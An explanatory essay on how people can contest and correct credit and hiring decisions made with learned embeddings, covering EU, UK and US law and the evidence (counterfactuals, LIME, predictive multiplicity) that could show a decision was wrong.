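# Contesting and correcting decisions made by large learned models

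## What does it mean to contest a decision, and why do learned representations make it hard?

Contesting an automated decision means challenging it as wrong and asking the organisation behind it to look again. The aim is to find any mistake and undo its effect, as it was when lenders and officials made decisions without computers. Mistakes have become harder to find because banks, employers, online platforms and public bodies now score people with large statistical models. Some of the newest models first convert a person's record into a long list of numbers that neither the person nor the engineers can read. The *decision subject* is the person whom a decision concerns, and the *decision maker* is the organisation that uses the model and answers for the result.

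### A refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank has a record of her salary, rent, card purchases, transfers and debts over the last 24 months. One entry, a $3,000 debt collection, belongs to someone else. Nobody notices the error, and the bank's software rejects her application.

The bank gets from the record to the refusal in three steps. First, a neural network turns the record into a list of, say, 1,024 numbers, which engineers call a vector, a learned representation or an *embedding*. Then a classifier, which is a much smaller formula, turns the embedding into a *score* between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that she will repay. Finally, the bank compares the score with a *threshold* it has chosen, here 0.80, and refuses everyone who scores below it.

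The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and its adjustable numbers, which no one sets by hand, are the *weights*. In *training*, engineers start from random values, feed in examples and measure how far the output is from the right answer. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats many times. Much of this can happen before anyone asks about loans, in a stage called pretraining that requires no information about who repaid. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) at the financial company Revolut hid parts of customers' histories and trained a network to fill the gaps, using 24 billion events from 26 million user records. In the simplest version of their method, they then froze the network and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings, as in the example. They tested it for credit scoring on past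 data only.

A linear classifier multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers by its own weight, adds up the products and converts the sum *s* to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). As an invented example, suppose the applicant's sum is 1.2. Her score is then 0.77, and the bank refuses the loan. Without the stranger's debt, her sum would have been 1.7 and her score 0.85, and the bank would have approved the loan.

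The nearest real counterpart is a system at Nubank, a digital bank. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a network of 330 million weights that turns a customer's transactions into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A second network combines the embedding with 291 conventional features, including credit-bureau scores, and estimates whether the customer would default after an increase in her credit limit. Nubank uses the system for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people. The decision concerns credit limits rather than first loans, but otherwise the resemblance is close. A stranger's debt could enter such a system as an entry among the transactions, or as part of a bureau score, in which case the bank may never see the entry itself.

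Fraud control works in a similar way but much faster. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of about 7 billion parameters (another word for weights) at the payments company Ant International. In a live test between June and October 2026, the model scored card payments, and from August other software turned its scores into decisions. This all happened within a quarter of a second, and interventions were limited to 0.5% of payments. The overall loss rate fell by 38% relative to an older model built from decision trees. Several other companies have pretrained networks on consumers' transactions, and *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, lists Visa and Featurespace alongside Revolut and Nubank.

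### Why a person can check a rule but not a coordinate

Suppose the bank had instead used an old-fashioned rule and refused anyone whose debts exceed their income. The applicant's file shows debts of $42,000 and a yearly income of $40,000. Both quantities have names, so she can check each against a document. She knows that she owes $39,000, so the debt figure must be wrong, and the $3,000 difference helps her find the entry that caused the error. She can also dispute the rule itself, for instance because it treats a mortgage like credit card debt. A clerk, a judge or a relative could follow every step of her argument.

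The 417th number in her embedding might be −0.83, and no payslip could confirm or refute it. The number depends on her whole history, and training gave it whatever role happened to reduce the error. That role need not be stable. If the bank treats the 1,024 numbers as a point in space and rotates the axes, every coordinate changes, but rotating the classifier's weights in the same way leaves every applicant with exactly the same score. This is because w·z = (Rw)·(Rz) for any rotation R, where z is the embedding and w the classifier's weights. The score therefore gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates to another, and there may be no answer to what the 417th number stands for.

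The bank's own staff are hardly better placed. Braithwaite and colleagues call the older practice, in which analysts write features such as average monthly spending by hand, "relatively interpretable", and say the learned features "may not be obvious to data scientists". They also found that nuFormer made some of the handwritten transaction features redundant and that they could remove 90% of those without loss. In one comparison, a model without the embedding ranked customers about 1% worse than the combined model, and a model without the conventional features about 2.8% worse. Losing 1% to gain legibility matters in credit, because the full system's gain of 1.25% was, by their account, three times what a successful new model usually brings.

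Hiring offers the same contrast. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking*, describe how the job site Indeed replaced a checklist with a learned score in the software that ranks candidates for recruiters to contact. Previously, a language model judged each candidate against every requirement separately, and a fixed formula added up the points. The replacement, a language model with 8 billion parameters, assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 5, and the score is the average grade weighted by those probabilities. A candidate with a low total could in principle have asked which requirement she had lost points on, but a learned score of 2.4 comes with no such breakdown. Recruiters still had reason to welcome the change, because the share of poor matches they saw fell by 27% in a live experiment. The system does not reject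 anyone itself, but a candidate far down the list may never hear from the recruiter.

The applicant's record is still legible, and the bank can test how the collection entry affected the result without anyone understanding the embedding's coordinates. It can delete the entry, run the application again and compare 0.77 with 0.85. But the applicant can no longer do the check herself, as she could by working through the rule by hand. She needs the bank's model, and so the cooperation of the party whose decision she disputes. She also needs a reason to suspect the entry in the first place, which she could have found by reading the rule but can't get from the embedding.

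### Four things to correct

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write an automated decision as a comparison, in which a lender approves a loan if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here x̃ is the applicant's features as the lender recorded them, p̂ is the model's estimate of the probability that she repays, and τ is a threshold that reflects how much risk of a wrong decision the lender accepts. The tilde and the hat mark two sources of error, since the recorded features can differ from the true features and the estimated probability from the true probability. If the model uses a learned representation, then p̂(x̃) = g(f(x̃)), where the network f produces an embedding and the classifier g scores it. A person who wants a correction may therefore want to correct the input, the representation, the model or the decision.

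The input is the record x̃. Of the four, it is the only one the applicant can read and the one for which she is likely to have proof, but proof may not be enough to get the record corrected. ProPublica (2026) followed Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit file contained her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. Her credit score fell by roughly 85 points. The loan's account manager confirmed that she was not responsible for the debt, but the three large US credit bureaus still declined to remove it. The number of files that contain someone else's debt is harder to establish. According to the *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), about 5.8 million of the 6.6 million complaints the agency received in 2025 concerned credit or consumer reporting. This figure does not measure how many files contain errors, and the agency warns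 that credit-repair firms misuse its complaint system.

No one can correct the representation, f(x̃), by hand, because no one knows which of the 1,024 numbers to change or by how much. The bank has to recompute it from a corrected record. This matters most where a company stores embeddings. For one part of Ant International's system, Han and colleagues compute a set of user embeddings in advance and look them up when a payment arrives, so a correction would not affect them until the next computation. Those embeddings also draw on the accounts linked to a user, so an error in someone else's record could affect a person whose own record has no errors.

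Correcting the model means changing the weights of f or g. The applicant would need this if her record were accurate but the network had learned to treat, for example, payments to a certain pharmacy as a sign of default. Engineers would have to retrain or alter the model, which would also change other applicants' scores. Her actual complaint doesn't require this, since the model may have worked as intended on a false record. The stranger's debt may also have been in the training data, in which case it affected the weights. In a system like Nubank's, whose credit model was trained on 203 million rows, the effect of one entry is probably small.

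Correcting the decision is separate from correcting the record. A loan officer can reverse the refusal and change nothing else, so the applicant gets her money but the false entry is still there for her next application. Or the bank can delete the entry without rerunning the application, which leaves the refusal in place. Even if the bank does rerun it, the score may rise only to 0.79, which is too low for her to get the loan, although the bank has accepted that she was right about the debt.

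### Contestability, recourse and justification

*Contestability* is the ability of a decision subject to challenge a past decision as wrong and have it reviewed and, where warranted, reversed. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call a decision contestable if the decision subject receives information that she can use as a basis for demanding its revocation, which they take to include review, correction and a rerun of the procedure. They distinguish two standards for how strong this information must be. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review, and it meets the overturn standard if it suffices to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard. A letter from the creditor that names another debtor would meet it. The rerun score of 0.85 would meet the overturn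 standard, but only the bank can produce that score.

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on what a person can change to get a different decision in the future, and it assumes the present decision is correct. Huang and Grote give the case of a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Such advice can be useful, but it is absurd when the decision rests on an error. The loan applicant might be told to reduce her debts by $3,000. The calculation would be correct, but she would be paying off a stranger's debt. Recourse also presupposes cooperation between the person and the organisation, whereas an organisation whose decision is contested may prefer not to find the error, for fear of liability or a loss of trust.

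*Justification*, in Huang and Grote's sense, concerns the use of the model as a whole, for everyone it may affect. It covers whether the model is reliable and whether its use is fair and legitimate. Developers and decision makers have to show this, whereas a decision subject who contests a single decision has to find the error in it. Using a model can be justified even if some of its decisions are wrong. If a model is right about 95 applicants in 100, the bank may be justified in using it, but the refused woman may still be one of the other five.

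Huang and Grote give an example similar to the loan applicant's. Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank's system refuses her because her ratio of debt to income is too high. The ratio is wrong because of a clerical error, outdated data or an incorrect formula. Their remedy is for the bank to confirm the record with her directly and then run the application again. This is sensible, and it also works for the loan applicant as long as the fault lies in the data. But Aisha could recompute her ratio from her own papers. If the ratio were replaced with an embedding, the clerical error and the outdated figure would still be visible in the record, but the incorrect formula would not be, because there is no correct formula for number 417 to compare it with.

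Huang and Grote deliberately keep their definition narrow, covering one person and one unfavourable decision. For simplicity, they also assume full automation; if a loan officer made the final decision, the applicant would also need to know how the officer interpreted the score. They contrast their definition with Alfrink and colleagues' 2023 account, in which contestability protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions by securing human intervention within a procedural relationship between decision subjects and those in control. This broader account covers a system's whole life, including the choice of data and the design of the model before any decision is made. It leads to *contestability by design*, which means building a system from the start so that people can challenge and correct its decisions.

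Huang and Grote would classify much of what Alfrink and colleagues include in contestation as justification. They separate the two because the information needed to justify using a model on a whole population may differ from what one refused person needs. Their narrower definition works better for the applicant with the false entry, since a certificate of the model's overall accuracy would not help her. It works less well when the fault is in the model's weights. An error that slightly lowers ten thousand scores may leave no single applicant with enough evidence to trigger a review, so someone with access to all ten thousand cases has to look for it.

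## What legal rights do people have to contest, correct or delete?

The refused applicant's rights depend on where she lives. In the European Union she can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles information about identifiable people. Article 22 covers automated decisions, and Articles 15, 16 and 17 give her rights over the data behind them. The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22. In the United States her best tool is a much older law on credit files.

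### Article 22 and automated decisions

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. The bank's refusal almost certainly qualifies, because the regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The word "solely" is the hardest part to apply. Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a "token review", according to the journalist Luis Rijo in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). So the rule still covers the bank if a clerk approves every score. But if a loan officer weighed the application and could have decided differently, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant has no right under it to contest the result.

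The same guidelines treat Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The three exceptions are automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. The bank would probably cite the contract exception, and would then have to let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as her health or ethnicity.

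Article 22 covers only one of the four things she might want to correct, the decision. It does not require the bank to delete the record of the stranger's debt, recompute the embedding or retrain the model.

Lenders often buy the score from another company. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a case in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and to erase entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender would have to give OQ an explanation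 it didn't have, while the bureau that had the information would have no duty to explain.

The test is harder to apply to a system like Nubank's, which combines bureau scores with an embedding and many other inputs. In the German case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal, but a lender that combines hundreds of inputs can argue that it does not draw strongly on any one of them.

### What a company must explain

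Articles 13 to 15 require a company that makes decisions covered by Article 22 to give the person affected "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check, and the customer wanted to know how the check had worked.

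Under the ruling, the company must explain concisely and intelligibly which procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply an adequate explanation.

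A company can comply with the ruling even if its model uses learned representations. The bank could follow the Court's suggestion by recalculating the score without the $3,000 debt collection and reporting that it rises from 0.77 to 0.85. Sending the applicant 1,024 coordinates and the classifier's weights would not be enough, nor would a letter stating that the bank uses a neural network. But the Court did not specify which changes a company has to test, so the bank could instead report that a higher salary would have led to approval. That would be true but would not help the applicant find the error.

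### The Uber fine

Regulators can enforce Article 22 without waiting for a court case. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, announced the fine on 8 October 2026 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or customer reviews were too low. If the reviews stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out.

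The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22 and had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The violations date from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped them. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

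A fine of this size gives other companies a strong reason to involve people in such decisions again. It does less for a driver who lost her account in 2019, because the money goes to the state and paying it doesn't get her case re-examined or her earnings replaced. The penalty also came years after the incidents the drivers complained about, and someone refused a loan usually needs the money sooner than that.

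### Access, rectification and erasure

The applicant first has to discover the error. Article 15 lets her ask the bank for a copy of her data, for its source if she did not supply it herself, and for the explanation discussed above. The bank normally has a month to answer. Article 15 does not itself give her a right to have the data corrected. If the bank stores an embedding under her name, the embedding is probably personal data too, because it is information about an identifiable person, but a copy of it would be of little use to her.

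Article 16 fits her problem most closely, because it requires the bank to correct inaccurate data without undue delay. While the bank checks whether she is correct, Article 18 lets her restrict its use of the disputed entry. Article 19 requires the bank to pass the correction on to anyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Complaints about false statements by chatbots also rely on Article 16.

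The meaning of rectification is less clear for an embedding, which nobody can correct by hand. The nearest guidance comes from Nowak (C-434/16), a 2017 case about an accountancy exam. The Court held that exam answers are personal data and that their accuracy depends on the purpose for which the examiner collected them, so a candidate can't use data protection law to correct wrong answers after the exam. But the data would be inaccurate if the examiner had mixed up the scripts and attributed someone else's answers to the candidate.

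The loan applicant's case resembles that of the mixed-up scripts, because her embedding was computed partly from a stranger's debt. By the same reasoning, the embedding describes her inaccurately, and the bank should recompute it from the corrected record. No ruling has settled whether this reasoning applies to stored embeddings. The argument would not give her a claim if a badly trained network had produced a misleading embedding from an accurate record, because no data would have been mixed up.

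Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased in certain situations, for example if the bank no longer needs it, if they withdraw the consent on which the bank relied, or if the bank processed it unlawfully. There are exceptions, such as for records the bank needs for legal claims. People can use this right to remove a true but damaging entry from a credit file. In two joined cases decided on the same day as the SCHUFA ruling on scores, the Court found that the bureau could not keep information about discharged debts for longer than the public insolvency register did, and that the people concerned could have it erased.

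The rights to rectification and erasure thus cover the input and, arguably, the stored representation. Neither right requires the bank to reconsider a decision it has already made, so an applicant who wants that has to rely on Article 22.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Whether these rights also reach the model depends on whether its weights contain personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Both risks are judged by considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to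 use.

In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority had taken a different view. It argued that large language models do not store any personal data, so a person's rights apply to a model's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself. The EDPB's approach allows the same conclusion in some cases, but the developer has to show that it is justified.

A credit model that outputs only a score between 0 and 1 may well pass the EDPB's test, because extracting one person's debt from its weights would be difficult, particularly if the bank lets no outsider query it. If it passes, Articles 16 and 17 would not apply to the model, even if its training data contained the false entry. A text-generating model that repeats customers' details is much less likely to pass.

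The opinion also covers models that a company trained unlawfully. An authority may, among other measures, order the company to erase the data it processed unlawfully or, if this is not possible, the whole training set or even the model itself. The measure has to be proportionate, so a single wrong entry would hardly justify deleting a model on which a bank's whole loan business depends.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

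The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision was not fully automated. Under Article 86, a person can ask for a clear explanation if an organisation based a significant decision about her on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and she considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk uses include credit scoring and recruitment, but not the detection of financial fraud. The article would therefore help a loan applicant even if a loan officer had genuinely reviewed her file. Article 86 gives no right to a correction or a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

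The start date of Article 86 is open to argument. The act originally set 2 August 2026 for most of its provisions, including Article 86. Amendments known as the AI omnibus then postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products to 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments took effect in July 2026, as Cornelißen notes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). But Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties for high-risk systems, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026, while a lender could reply that the right covers nothing until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

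### Proposed changes to the GDPR

A second package, the data part of the Digital Omnibus, would change Article 22 itself. The present text gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with some exceptions. The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 instead allowed companies to make such decisions under conditions close to those exceptions. It also weakened the test for contracts. Today the applicant can argue that automation was not necessary for her loan because a loan officer could have made the decision. The Commission's wording would rule out this argument. The digital rights network EDRi warned in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that automated decisions could become the default in credit and employment.

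The Council of the EU, in which the member states negotiate, moved away from this proposal. Its first compromise dropped the change to Article 22, as EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A second compromise, described in the Council's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The Commission's looser contract test remained in the preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them as an article does. The Council's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the "right not to be subject to a decision" and kept the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest.

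The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The spring drafts show the direction of the talks on Article 22, but they don't establish the adopted wording, and other parts of the package changed a good deal over the summer. For example, the April compromise deleted an article that let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" when they use personal data for AI, but the adopted text contains such an article again.

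That article affects erasure because, if companies can train models without consent, people have no consent to withdraw. A person who wants her data removed then has to object or show that the training was unlawful. In *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, founder Max Schrems called the change a "digital expropriation of Europeans". The Council's text refers to the existing right to object, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway.

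A less prominent amendment could affect the applicant sooner. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A bank might have used this against someone gathering evidence for a dispute over a loan. The Council's May draft required the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, which is much harder to meet. But its preamble counted requests intended "to adversely affect a judicial procedure" as abusive, and a lender in litigation might try to rely on that phrase.

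None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and negotiations on a final text can begin only after that.

### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom has made a change similar to the one the Commission wanted. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A company may now make significant decisions by automated means on any ordinary legal ground, though tighter conditions apply if it uses sensitive data. It must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A refused borrower in London therefore has much the same right to challenge the bank's decision as one in Paris, but can no longer argue that the bank should not have automated it.

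California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology, and their main duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including those on lending, housing and employment. People have the right to be notified before a business uses the technology on them, to get information about its logic and the result, and to opt out. In many cases, a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The loan applicant might gain little, because the underlying privacy statute excludes much of the data covered by federal laws on financial privacy and credit reporting.

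California's legislators have also tried to regulate automated decisions at work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one bill, SB 7, in October 2025. As introduced in 2026, its successor, SB 947, would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 came closest to what the applicant needs. Under the Act as passed, a company that used a high-risk system to refuse someone a loan or a job had to state the principal reasons, how far the system had contributed, and what data the system had used. The company also had to let the applicant correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. The Act thus combined data correction and review of the decision in one procedure. In 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026. Accounts from June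 and October 2026 conflict on which version of the law is in force and since when, so an applicant in Colorado cannot safely assume that she has these rights as passed.

### The American right to dispute a file

In the rest of the United States, the applicant would turn to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. If the bank refused her because of a credit report, it must tell her so and name the bureau that supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute the $3,000 entry. The bureau must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything wrong or that it cannot verify. If she asks, it must also notify lenders that recently received the old report. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to the specific reasons for the refusal, which might point her to the entry.

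These rights are more detailed than anything in the GDPR about errors in a credit file, and they have deadlines. But they depend on the quality of the investigation. Rebecca Sheppard, for example, could not get the bureaus to remove her ex-husband's student loan from her file. Even a successful dispute corrects only the input to the lender's decision. The lender does not have to rerun the old application, so the applicant has to reapply, and the original terms may no longer be available.

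A lawsuit may extend the act to scores that employers use. In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, a company whose software rates candidates for employers. They argue that these ratings are consumer reports, which the act defines to include information used for hiring about a person's character or personal characteristics. If they are right, employers would have to give candidates a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and candidates could dispute its contents.

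This would help a candidate whose profile listed the wrong degree, but it would help less with the rating itself. The act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from the general duty to disclose a person's file, and Eightfold could argue that a rating of someone's fit for a job is such a predictor. A rating is also harder to dispute than a degree, because a candidate has no document to prove that hers should have been a four instead of a two.

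### What the laws leave open

Most of these laws let a person challenge a decision but do not specify what evidence she must receive to do so. Some scholars argue that the GDPR already entitles people to specific kinds of evidence, but its text does not list any. Article 22 does not require the bank to give the applicant the score it would have produced without the stranger's debt. It also sets no deadline of its own for the review and does not specify what the reviewer must examine. A loan officer could confirm the refusal after checking only that the original score is below the threshold. The applicant could object, probably correctly, that the GDPR's general duty of accuracy forbids the bank to rely on a score computed from false data, but she would have to know that the officer had used the original score.

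The laws are even less specific about changes to the model. One of the few relevant provisions, in the Council's May draft, covers sensitive data that a developer collected by accident. The developer must erase such data from the AI model once it finds them. If erasure would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer may leave the data there as long as it prevents the model from using them to produce outputs. Nothing comparable covers a model that has learned to treat payments to a certain pharmacy as a sign of default. An applicant who uncovered that error could get her own refusal reversed under Article 22, but the bank could keep using the same weights to score the pharmacy's other customers.

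## What evidence would show that a decision was wrong?

A right to contest a decision does little for someone who has no evidence to show the reviewer. The evidence she needs depends on what counts as wrong, which can be unclear in lending. The bank scored the applicant at 0.77, so it estimated that she would probably repay, but it followed its rules in refusing her. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the senses in which such a decision can be wrong and ask what evidence could establish each. They judge the decision by the decision maker's own aims and tolerance for risk. Most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a bank that takes its standards seriously has a reason to reverse a decision that doesn't meet them.

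### What counts as a correct decision

The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y be 1 if applicant i would repay and 0 if she would not. Freiesleben and colleagues then define three decisions, where 1 means approval:

- the *normatively correct* decision, d*(i) = y
- the *epistemically correct* decision, d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and otherwise 0
- the *actual* decision, d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and otherwise 0

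Here p(x) is the true probability that a person with features x repays, and τ is again the threshold. The actual decision uses the recorded features x̃ and the model's estimate p̂ instead.

Suppose that 85% of people with the applicant's true record repay, and that the bank lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is at least 80%. Refusing her was then epistemically wrong. Whether it was also normatively wrong depends on whether she herself would have repaid, and nobody will find out, because she never got the loan. If a man with a true probability of 60% would have repaid, refusing him was a normative error but not an epistemic one. The bank accepted errors of that kind when it chose its threshold.

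The true probability p(x) is harder to determine when the model's input x is a whole transaction history. If x consisted of an income band and an age group, the bank could count how many such people repaid. But probably no one else has the applicant's exact 24 months of transactions, so the bank has no comparable group to count. The idea of an epistemic error still makes sense, but the evidence for one has to be indirect.

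Freiesleben and colleagues rank the possible findings by how strong a case they make for reversal:

| Level | What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match what the person would actually do, or did | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision does not match what her true features warrant | Wrong feature values, predictive multiplicity |
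| Somewhere contestability | The model's decision is wrong for some similar set of features | A counterfactual or an Anchor, with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some similar set of features | LIME, with a sound intuition |

If a person's recorded features are accurate, an epistemic error in her case means that there is an error somewhere nearby, but an error nearby does not mean there is one in her case.

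### Why explaining the model is not enough

Many researchers expect people to contest decisions by comparing an explanation of the model with common sense. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on a public set of 1,000 German credit records, and the tree rejected an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344. A counterfactual explanation, which finds a similar input with a different result, showed that the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for slightly more money should help.

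The applicant can fairly conclude that the tree has made a mistake. If the two requests deserve the same answer and got different ones, one of the answers is wrong. But the wrong answer may be the approval, in which case the lender could fix the inconsistency by refusing both requests.

In a small example from the paper, a single feature x runs from 0 to 1, the true probability of repayment equals x, and the lender should approve applicants whose probability is above 0.5. A badly fitted model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. A woman at x = 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. She learns that a nearly identical man at 0.26 got an estimate of 0.52 and a loan. (Freiesleben and colleagues put him at 0.25, but that gives exactly 0.50, which their own rule refuses.) She is right that the lender should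 treat them alike, but it should have refused them both, because their true probabilities are 0.20 and 0.26. Her evidence shows only that the lender was wrong to approve him.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) supports an even weaker conclusion. It samples the model's output at points around a person and fits a linear formula to the results, with a positive or negative weight for each feature. In the same example, LIME would give x a negative weight for someone at x = 0.60, although a higher x actually means a better borrower. The model's probabilities there are wrong, and it estimates hers at 0.80 instead of 0.60. Yet every decision within 0.1 of her is correct, because the true and estimated probabilities are both above the threshold.

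Anchors are rules under which the model almost always gives the same answer, such as "refuse if the loan runs for more than 31 months and the current account is nearly empty". A person can compare an anchor with a rule she believes in, for example that large savings are enough to justify a loan. If her rule is correct and covers the applicant, it shows that the decision to refuse the loan was wrong, even without an anchor. Freiesleben and colleagues treat a conflict between the rule and an anchor as proof only of an error somewhere nearby, but the rule in their counterexample doesn't cover the person in question. It applies only to people below 0.5, and that person is at 0.55. In practice, such a rule is hard to establish, since heavy debts can outweigh large savings.

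These results concern the evidence needed to reverse a decision. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, and an odd counterfactual might meet that standard. But almost every model is wrong somewhere, so if any odd counterfactual close to an applicant's case were enough, nearly everyone the bank refuses could demand a review. An applicant has a stronger argument if she can connect the oddity to her own result.

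### When equally good models disagree

One way to get closer to the individual case is to retrain the model. Engineers make many choices that have little to do with credit, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Different choices would have produced a model that was just as accurate overall but gave different results for some people. This is called *predictive multiplicity*. Researchers call the set of equally good models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.

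Suppose the bank has 100 such models, of which 63 refuse the applicant and 37 approve her. Only one answer is epistemically correct, so either 37 or 63 of the models are wrong about her, and a model drawn at random is wrong with a probability of at least 0.37. In general, this lower bound is the smaller of the two shares, so it cannot exceed one half. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this assuming that her recorded features are accurate.

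The bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it will decide, so it doesn't mean there is a 37% chance that her refusal was wrong. The bank's model is one of the 63 that refuse her, and those 63 are either all right about her or all wrong, but the split alone doesn't show which. It does show that the result depended partly on choices that had nothing to do with her. That is a good reason for a person to look at her file, but not yet a reason to reverse the refusal.

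A split between models also matters less if one of them is less accurate on the disputed cases. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, build on an argument by Roth and colleagues that if two models disagree substantially about a group of cases, at least one must be performing worse there. Their method finds the pair of models that disagree most, uses held-out data to identify which is less accurate on the disputed cases, and shifts that model's predictions towards the recorded outcomes and the average of all the models. When repeated, this process often brought disagreement close to zero without much loss of accuracy.

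If the bank did this, all 100 models might predict that the applicant would default, and Haghighat and colleagues describe the reconciled predictions as harder to challenge. That is fair if held-out data showed that some models were wrong about people like her, but less fair if the predictions only moved towards their average. Another step in their toolkit, outlier correction, can flip the recorded outcome of a past case that the models confidently got wrong. In lending, a borrower who repaid despite all predictions could then be recorded in the training data as a defaulter, even though such borrowers are the best evidence that a refused applicant might also be an exception.

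How many people are affected depends on the system. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and tested them on people released in 2019. On average, two models agreed about 91% of people, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70%. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the threshold. But the models were simple scoring formulas under strict constraints, which Singh and Castillo think may have kept disagreement low.

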